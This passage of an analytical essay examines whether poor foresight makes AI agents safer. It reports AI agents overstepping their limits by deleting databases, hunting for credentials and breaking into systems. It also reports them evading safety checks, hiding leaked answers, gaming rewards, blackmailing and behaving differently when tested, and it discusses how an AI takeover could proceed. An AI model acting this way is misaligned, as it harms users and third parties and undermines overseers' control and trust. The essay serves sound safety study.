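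A 2026 incident at Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell the two failures apart. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful about this, the model ended it in a way that stopped all similar evaluations for every user.

The warnings gave the model the information it needed, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the model considered the other users' jobs when it issued the command. It might have predicted that they would stop and gone ahead anyway, or it might have assumed that the command would affect only one job. In either case, a person who issued the command after those warnings would have been at least negligent.

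Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. Yet in tests that isolated the model's decisions from its abilities, every version of the model appeared safer than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. One test required the model to finish a difficult task under time pressure, with nobody to ask and a strong temptation to disrupt other people's work. The final version took a destructive action 0.3% of the time and gave up too easily another 0.5%. Both rates were lower than for any earlier model tested, so the model had not become safer simply by giving up more often.

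To explain how a more careful model can pose more risk, Anthropic compares it to a seasoned mountain guide. The guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs, and an accident there is worse. The expected damage from an agent depends on the same three quantities:

damage = number of tasks × rate of reckless actions × average damage per reckless action

Suppose an older agent handles 1,000 tasks a month and acts recklessly in 1% of them, causing damage that takes an hour to repair each time. Repairs take 10 hours a month. A newer agent acts recklessly in only 0.3% of its tasks, but people trust it with 10,000 tasks a month and with shared systems, where each mistake takes 20 hours to repair. Its repairs take 600 hours a month.

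A new model is not always more careful than the last. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test based on real sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. In these sessions, a Claude model had done something destructive without adequate permission, such as deleting files or changing a live database. The researchers cut each record off just before the destructive act and had different models continue for up to eight actions. Another model simulated most of the computer's responses.

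Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to take destructive actions, and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its destructive actions also tended to have wider effects, for instance on a shared database instead of code on one machine. It bypassed safeguards more often than Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, so any extra foresight it had did not make it the most careful.

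The test began at moments when a model had already gone wrong once, so its results can't be treated as everyday rates. Anthropic says that destructive behavior remained rare in absolute terms, and that it flagged 1–2% of sessions. At that rate, a company running 500 agent sessions a day would still have 5 to 10 flagged daily, though many of them might involve easily repaired damage.

The judge in this test saw only the models' actions, not their reasoning, so the scores measure recklessness in Anthropic's sense and don't show whether the models foresaw the damage.

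### What the models represented while they acted

Anthropic's researchers also identified features in the models' activations for concepts such as "security risk". They trained another model to describe activations in words, although its descriptions sometimes include made-up details. When Mythos Preview broke rules, features that suggested some awareness of the violation were often active.

"Some awareness" could mean representing an action as risky without representing it as wrong. In one session, a user asked an early version of the model to submit a signed code change, which required credentials it didn't have. The model explained this, and the user replied that it had managed before. The model then searched the machine for credentials that nobody had given it. During the search, features for security risks, data leaks and persisting after failure were active. Anthropic found evidence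 that the model represented the search as possibly unsafe or out of bounds, but no clear evidence that the model represented it as wrong.

In another session, an automated safety check stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed that the check was right, then planned a way around it. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbal descriptions of its activations suggested that it regarded the workaround as legitimate. A court would struggle to decide whether a person in that state of mind was consciously disregarding a risk or had talked themselves out of believing in it.

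The June results are similar. The summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 says that the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. The evidence supports the narrower claim in the detailed findings, that this is true in "some cases". One case was clear from the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals. The model wrote that its way around a network restriction could count as evading security controls, and it used the method anyway. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it checked.

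In the credentials case, the researchers strengthened the feature for "unsafe and risky code" to test whether such features affect the model's behavior. The model often flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. When they weakened the feature instead, the model didn't consider the search and pursued the task by ordinary means. The same information seems to have led the model to consider the dangerous method and, when strong enough, to reject it. In some other settings, moderately strengthening such a feature made misconduct more likely, and only stronger changes led to refusals.

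These experiments suggest that an agent can register a risk too weakly to act on it. This state falls between the legal categories and may be common. It would also explain why Mythos Preview was less likely to act destructively when it deliberated in writing before its next action. Deliberating apparently made the risks more prominent. Strengthening representations of caution or frustration led to more deliberation and fewer destructive actions, while strengthening representations of calm had the opposite effect.

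This seems to conflict with *Agent Meltdowns*, where more thinking effort did not reduce unsafe behavior. An agent that encounters an error may use the extra thinking to find a way around it. If so, more thinking would help only if the agent also considered whether to continue.

### Newer models

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, the model respected explicit limits more often than Mythos 5 did, but in fewer than one in 10,000 cases it still overstated what users had authorized. Anthropic also raised its overall rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

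The company found that its own training was part of the cause. About half of the environments in which the model practiced using a computer either rewarded some form of hacking or made it possible. Some rewarded guessing credentials, and the habit carried over to other situations. Like the agents that learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile, the model could learn this from reward alone, without foreseeing any harm.

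Anthropic explained that older models had been unable to find these openings and that it hadn't checked again with newer ones. It then audited all of its computer-use environments, temporarily removed the flawed ones and added others that discourage hacking. The older models' lack of skill seems to have kept them from learning the habit of hacking, which limited harm only until a more capable model trained in the same environments.

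### Damage outside the companies' tests

One of the best-known losses caused by a deployed agent happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Although he had ordered a freeze on changes, the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it.

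The agent later wrote that it had "panicked", but this is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a language model can produce a plausible confession for almost any action. The freeze shows that the agent had been told not to make changes, but not whether it expected its command to empty the database. Its false statement about recovery is clearer evidence of poor prediction. If Lemkin had believed it, the data would have stayed lost.

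Agents can also affect people who never chose to use them, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during security tests by the same outside partner. In the partner's setup, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

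In these cases, an agent can correctly predict whether a command will work but be wrong about its consequences. Suppose an agent believes what it has been told about who owns a computer, and predicts that its login will succeed. The login succeeds, so the forecast gets a perfect score, but the computer actually belongs to a real company. Better predictions of how computers respond would not have corrected the agent's false belief about the owner, although a more suspicious agent might have checked.

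### When weak foresight limits harm and when it adds to it

Poor foresight can limit what an agent achieves, which is part of why LeCun dismisses the risk of extinction. But it can also cause the accidents he warns about. Which effect is larger depends on the situations the agent encounters.

Suppose a company's agents encounter some goals that are harmful to achieve, like posting the death threat, and some hidden hazards in otherwise harmless tasks, like the script that deletes everything. An agent with weak foresight achieves 20% of the harmful goals but runs into 50% of the hazards. An agent with strong foresight achieves 80% of the harmful goals and runs into 10% of the hazards. If every case does one unit of damage, the totals depend on the mix:

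| | 10 harmful goals, 40 hazards | 40 harmful goals, 10 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Weak foresight | 22 | 13 |
| Strong foresight | 12 | 33 |

With these numbers, better foresight reduces the damage whenever there are more than 1.5 hazards for each harmful goal. An office assistant with honest users probably meets far more hazards than harmful goals. For an agent that works for criminals or has learned to pursue a harmful goal, better foresight could easily increase the damage.

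The example leaves out how agents get access. A company would not give an agent access to a live database if it failed at most of its work, so incompetence also limits harm by making people unwilling to rely on the agent. This protection fails if an agent is good at its assigned tasks but bad at foreseeing side effects. People give it access because it does those tasks well, and they discover its weakness only when something breaks. For example, a coding agent can fix the bug it was assigned and break the login system for other users.

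Neither idea has been tested with foresight as the only difference between agents. In BLIND-ACT, the small models differed from the large ones in many ways besides foresight. Anthropic's models gained skill, access and new training together. A better experiment would give two agents the same skills and permissions, but show only one accurate forecasts of side effects. For now, the evidence that weak foresight adds to harm comes mainly from incidents, and nobody knows how many accidents better forecasts would have prevented.

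Still, the incidents show that poor foresight doesn't make an agent safe. At most, it makes the agent worse at harmful tasks that need foresight, and some don't, such as deleting a database with a single command.

### Whether better prediction helps an agent that already knows

A simple decision rule separates bad forecasts from bad priorities. Suppose an agent goes ahead whenever

*B* > *w* × *p* × *D*

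where *B* is the value of finishing the task, *D* is the possible damage, *p* is the agent's estimate of how likely the damage is, and *w* is how much weight it gives to damage suffered by others. Let *B* be 10, *D* be 1,000 and the true probability be 5%. An agent with accurate beliefs and a weight of 1 compares 10 with 50 and stops.

A negligent agent that puts the probability at 0.1% compares 10 with 1 and proceeds. A more accurate forecast would stop it. An agent that knows the true probability but has a weight of 0.1 compares 10 with 5 and also proceeds, even though its forecast is already right.

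Better prediction can make the second agent more dangerous. If it had overestimated the probability at 20%, it would have compared 10 with 20 and stopped. Correcting that estimate would lead it to go ahead.

Foresight can also help an agent hide what it has done. An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read. It used the answer but widened the margin of error it reported, reasoning that the result should look "tight but not implausibly tight". It had to predict what would make a reader suspicious. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code records, and none by the final version. But an agent that is inclined to conceal things does so more effectively when it has a better model of its overseers.

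Simulated tests make it hard to measure how much weight an agent gives to harm. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other models and told it that only the most profitable agents would survive. Fable 5 described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it. It also reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were part of the simulation. It correctly predicted that no real customer would lose money, so an agent that gives full weight to real harm might do the same. However, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even in the simulation.

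In 43% of the audit records for November's Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's tools indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse, so good results in a simulation may not carry over to real systems.

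When an agent represents a risk only weakly, there are easier remedies than building a better world model. Strengthening the features and deliberating in writing both made Mythos Preview more careful by giving more influence to information it already had. Developers can also change which actions training rewards, because better forecasting would not remove an incentive to act aggressively. Anthropic traced some of Mythos Preview's aggressive behavior to training data that had reinforced closely related actions, and overeager behavior became more common later in training.

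Better prediction is more useful if someone other than the agent acts on it. Replit responded to Lemkin's loss by separating the databases its agent uses for development from live ones, which protects the live data whether the agent acts carelessly or knowingly. A separate safety check can offer similar protection against actions that no fixed barrier covers. When Mythos Preview tried to get around a check that had blocked its script, the check caught the second attempt too, and the model then wrote the script without the dangerous setting.

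## Whether unprecedented, high-stakes plans need simulated consequences

Premise 1 of the harmlessness argument, that dangerous goal pursuit needs foresight, is most convincing when the goal is to take lasting control of the world away from humanity. An agent can delete a company's database with a single command and no foresight, but a takeover is much harder. As with the household robot that sets out to disable every off switch in one night, past rewards can't have taught the agent how to do it, and a failed first attempt would alert people who could shut it down. A takeover is also hard to practice, because no training environment contains the world's governments and armies. If neither habit nor feedback is enough, the agent apparently has to simulate the consequences of its plans to choose between them.

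Much of the evidence against premise 1 does not count against this novelty argument, because Leela needed an enormous number of training games and drug-resistant bacteria emerged only after an enormous number of failures.

Some researchers who worry about an AI takeover similarly think the danger comes from systems that can plan for real-world outcomes, as people do, and choose actions to bring them about. Some have argued that language models can't do this and are therefore safe at any size, but that they will also never make major scientific discoveries, because discovery requires the same ability. If they are right, developers who give AI the ability to make such discoveries will also make it dangerous.

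### How much depends on the first attempt

Suppose a takeover needs ten steps, and each attempt at a step works with probability *p*. When an attempt fails, people notice and stop the whole plan with probability *d*. Otherwise the agent tries again. Its chance of eventually completing a step is then

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

and its chance of completing the plan is this number to the tenth power:

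| Chance that a failed attempt ends the plan | Attempts work 70% of the time | Attempts work 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 10% | 66% | 95% |
| 50% | 14% | 77% |
| 100% | 3% | 60% |

Choosing well the first time matters far more when the agent can't try again than when it nearly always can. The novelty argument assumes that a takeover belongs near the bottom of the table. It also assumes that only foresight could raise the agent's success rate from 70% to 95%, but practice might do the same.

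### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds foresight into the danger he describes. He asks whether AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070, and he concentrates on systems with three properties:

- Advanced capabilities: they outperform the best humans at tasks that give great power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
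- Agentic planning: they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent fairly accurately what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people.

A strategically aware agent could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use that knowledge when it plans. AlphaGo plans, but it isn't strategically aware because its model covers only the Go board.

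These conditions explain why an agent might seek power that nobody intended it to have. Money, computers and freedom from being switched off are useful for almost any objective, and an agent that understands this has a reason to acquire them. Carlsmith contrasts such an agent with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. He thinks people could more easily contain the harm from AI systems that don't seek power, because those systems wouldn't resist. In 2021 he put the chance of a catastrophe of this kind at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%.

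Premise 1 is therefore true by definition for the systems Carlsmith considers. But he says this is only one version of the worry about AI, so his conditions don't rule out a catastrophe caused by other systems.

Unprecedented, high-stakes plans don't require simulation in any strict sense. Carlsmith allows any algorithm, as long as the system behaves so much like something that plans with a model that people can predict its behavior by assuming it does. An implicit world model, spread through a network's weights, could be enough. MuZero clearly qualifies as a planner and a thermostat clearly doesn't, but he leaves open whether AlphaStar does.

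A planner can also consist of parts that don't plan. In Carlsmith's example, one program proposes business strategies, another predicts their effect on a company's earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. Together they do a chief executive's strategic planning. So even if a language model has no world model, a system that combines it with a good predictor might have one.

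Carlsmith expects developers to build planners mainly because he considers planning especially powerful in complex, unfamiliar settings that offer few chances for trial and error. This is a milder form of the novelty argument. But he also warns against assuming that a task requires an ability just because people use that ability to do it. Such claims about AI have a poor record, he says. For example, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played StarCraft planned at all, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. The same caution should apply to the claim that a takeover requires planning, though no one can safely test that claim.

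### New plans from practiced parts

A plan can be new as a whole even if every part of it is familiar. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, who heads the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described some possible parts of an AI takeover. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he said an AI system could recruit human allies, play people with conflicting goals off against each other, and create confusion about whether an AI or a government was causing the trouble. People have used such tactics for centuries and written a great deal about them, and language models learn from that writing.

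Christiano also gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, which *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes. To complete a challenge, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. A maintainer of the software stood in its way. The agent hid evidence of what it had done, broke into the maintainer's email, and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. Each of these tricks is old, but the agent probably hadn't practiced this combination.

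The case is less clear as evidence about foresight. Christiano presents the agent's thinking as a series of questions, such as whether it could create fake users to put social pressure on the maintainers. If the agent wrote something like this before acting, it was considering what its options would achieve, and such written reasoning can contain genuine predictions. But the wording is Christiano's, and the agent may have dealt with one obstacle at a time, like the agents in *Agent Meltdowns* that kept trying something broader whenever an error blocked them.

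A defender of the novelty argument can reply that choosing the right combination is itself a new problem. An agent with ten practiced skills can use five different ones in a row in 30,240 ways. Steps that work separately may also interfere with each other. For example, each ally an agent recruits makes its plan harder to keep secret. Rewards for the separate skills don't show which sequences will work.

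This reply is convincing for a plan whose early steps determine whether later ones can succeed, but less so if the agent can see the result of each step before choosing the next, because it then never has to compare whole sequences of steps.

### New proofs and failed attempts

Recent AI results in mathematics show that language models can do more than repeat what they have practiced. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a thread of short posts begun in 2024, OpenAI researchers told the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster that an internal model had proved that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations can become infinite in a finite time, even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. These equations describe how fluids flow, and such a proof would resolve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the best-known questions in mathematics. The model couldn't have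 learned the proof as a habit if nobody had found it before.

Some of the ideas may have come from people. Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year, with help from AI, and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster worried that OpenAI might have trained on those sessions. But they had released proofs only of related problems, so the model seems to have gone further than the work it could have copied.

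This result is a problem for those who believed that language models could neither make major discoveries nor plot a takeover, because if both depend on one ability, language models may now have some of it. However, trying something new is unusually low-risk in mathematics. A failed attempt at a proof uses some computing time and alerts no one, so a model can fail a thousand times and still succeed. People can also check a finished proof before relying on it, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did with theirs in Lean, a program that verifies each step.

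A takeover offers neither advantage, because a failed attempt could end the plan and no program can verify in advance how a government will respond to an attack on its power grid. The closest substitute for such a program would be an accurate model of how governments behave, which is what the agent needs according to the novelty argument. The proof is therefore good evidence that AI can find new solutions, but weak evidence that it could carry out a new plan that has to work on the first try.

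### Practicing a takeover in pieces

An agent can't rehearse a whole takeover, but it might practice most of its parts. It could break into disposable copies of computer systems, manage simulated companies and talk to many people. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano writes that someone who wants to win a person's vote can either build a model to predict the person's behavior or try many ways of persuading them and see what works.

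Practicing only some of a plan's steps can make the plan much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an even chance of working and only one attempt allowed. The plan has a 0.1% chance of success. If the agent practices nine steps until each works 99% of the time, the chance rises to 46%, even though the agent has never tried the tenth.

The reply to this calculation is strongest against its assumption that the steps don't affect one another. The agent can't practice combining the steps, or dealing with officials' reactions once they suspect what is happening. What it learns in a simulation may also fail in the real world, a problem engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

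Christiano doubts that this gap would protect people for long. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview recorded around the time of the lectures, summarizes his view that even a system trained entirely inside a data center could have abilities that left humans very little chance of controlling it. But he is talking about systems much better than people at almost everything, presumably including predicting consequences. His claim weakens the premise that a takeover is hard to practice for, but it doesn't show that an agent could succeed without foresight.

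The premise that nobody can retry a takeover also depends on people noticing a failed attempt, understanding what it was, and preventing every other AI system from trying again. So far, when agents have misbehaved, developers have usually fixed the problem and released another version. If each attempt has only a 3% chance of success but nobody recognizes the failures, about 24 independent attempts give roughly even odds that at least one succeeds. However, people who overlook a suspicious login may still recognize an attempt to seize a power grid. They may also learn from early failures, which would lower the odds for later attempts.

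### When a model has to work out the harmful step

A study from November 2026 compares how often a model does harm when it knows which step would serve its goal and when it has to work that out. Earlier tests had found that language models would sometimes blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, wrote a set of conflicts with the same structure, in which a model must either do something harmful or lose a goal it has been given. They embedded 94 of them in a simulated mailbox and ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, 1,880 times in each of three versions:

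| What the model has at the start | Runs that ended in the harmful action |
|---|---|
| The relevant messages, and a statement that the harmful action is the only way to protect the goal | 45.3% |
| The relevant messages only | 25.4% |
| A mailbox that it has to search for the facts | 2.8% |

In the version where the model had to search the mailbox, it took the harmful action in 2.8% of runs and refused in about 13%. The other 84% ended without it doing either. Jaipersaud and Creager therefore attribute the low rate of harm mostly to runs in which the model never resolved the conflict, rather than to refusals. An evaluator who saw only the 2.8% figure might have thought the model was much more principled than it was.

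These results somewhat support the novelty argument, since the model did less harm when it had to infer what its actions would achieve. In a separate test with no mailbox, the model first chose between harm and refusal and then acted. When the researchers inserted the harmful choice as its answer, it took the harmful action about 98% of the time, compared with about 3% when they inserted a refusal. So, at least in that simple setting, very little stopped the model from acting on a harmful choice once it was made.

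But besides supplying a prediction, the statement in the first version rules out safer alternatives by describing the harmful action as the only way to protect the goal. The model may also treat the statement as a hint about what the user wants. Searching the mailbox tests whether the model can find out how things are, which is different from predicting what an action will do.

The answer format mattered at least as much. When the researchers put the same conflicts into a single prompt, the model chose harm in 47.8% of its answers if it described its next action in a sentence, and in 73.8% if it had to issue the action as a command. That is a rise of 26 percentage points, compared with 20 points from naming the harmful step in the mailbox.

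The study covers only one older model. A more capable agent might easily search the mailbox and infer the harmful step without help, which could largely eliminate the differences between the versions. The harmful action was also a single command that ended the run, so the experiment can't show how a model would manage a long plan in which each step changes the effect of the next.

### Losing control without a plan

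The novelty argument assumes that humanity could lose control only if some agent planned to take it. Christiano's 2019 post describes two scenarios, and the first involves no such plan. AI gets better at pursuing measurable goals, such as raising profits or reducing reported crime, and trial and error is enough to produce this improvement. Companies learn to manipulate their customers, and police forces learn to suppress complaints instead of preventing crime. People correct some of these problems, but the system eventually becomes too complicated for them to understand, and human reasoning has less and less influence on what happens.

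*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar scenario in more detail. The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and people lose much of their influence as customers. A government that collects most of its taxes from AI companies also has less reason to care what its citizens want.

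No one has to intend this outcome. A company may give up human oversight because competitors that have done so are making decisions faster. Kulveit and colleagues think people might remain rich for a while but have little say in how the economy develops. In the worst case, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford basic necessities. By then the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible, even though no AI systems had coordinated to seize power.

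A gradual loss would give people time to notice and react, and many attempts at correcting their mistakes, but they would first have to agree that something is wrong. Christiano expects real disagreement about that while people are getting richer. A country that slows down may also fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence the governments that might restrain them.

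People might also interrupt the process without trying to prevent disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crisis or a political backlash against unemployment could slow AI development long before people lost control. This makes the gradual scenario less certain, but it doesn't show that the scenario requires foresight.

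A better defense of premise 1 is that the AI systems in these scenarios do predict things. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to hand decisions to AI partly because it will be better at anticipating market trends. But a system can predict next year's sales without predicting, or caring, that people will have less influence in thirty years. The danger comes from consequences like this, which the system never considers. If premise 1 requires only that a dangerous agent predict something, the gradual scenario is compatible with it. If it requires the agent to foresee the loss of control, the scenario is a counterexample, unless one denies that any agent in it is pursuing a dangerous goal. The same difficulty arose with pathogens, and that reply makes the harmlessness argument no more reassuring here.

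Christiano's other scenario is much closer to Carlsmith's. Training produces systems that seek influence and understand the world in detail. They make themselves useful and look harmless as long as that serves them. Then a war, a cyberattack or some other shock causes so many automated systems to fail together that people can't recover. The influence-seeking systems then no longer have a reason to behave well. Waiting for the right moment takes considerable foresight, so this part of the post supports the novelty argument.

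### Christiano's warning

By November 2026, Christiano thought an AI takeover could be close. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened his Toronto lectures by saying there was a high risk of one within three years. He meant a situation in which AI systems make the important decisions on Earth, as people do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. He told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and that without a slowdown there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that year.

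Christiano is an industry insider who had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. That month, he wrote of a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as quoted in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). His probabilities are still personal judgments, and no experiment has measured them.

Christiano's reason, according to Field, is that training rewards AI systems for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Systems can learn to do this without foresight, as did the agents that learned to step back and forth on an arrow tile. Gaming the grading explains how an AI system could come to pursue something nobody wanted, but not how it could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. For that, Christiano relies on his expectation that AI will soon be much better than people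 at almost everything.

Christiano's disagreement with LeCun is partly about timing. Both could accept that a sudden takeover requires planning ability that present language models lack. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and engineers to keep it under control, whereas Christiano thinks developers could, within a year, build systems they can't control.

It may be hard to tell from tests who is right. Christiano also said in Toronto, as Gibbs reports, that AI systems can recognize when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator is looking for. So a system that could plan a takeover might do badly on a test of that ability.
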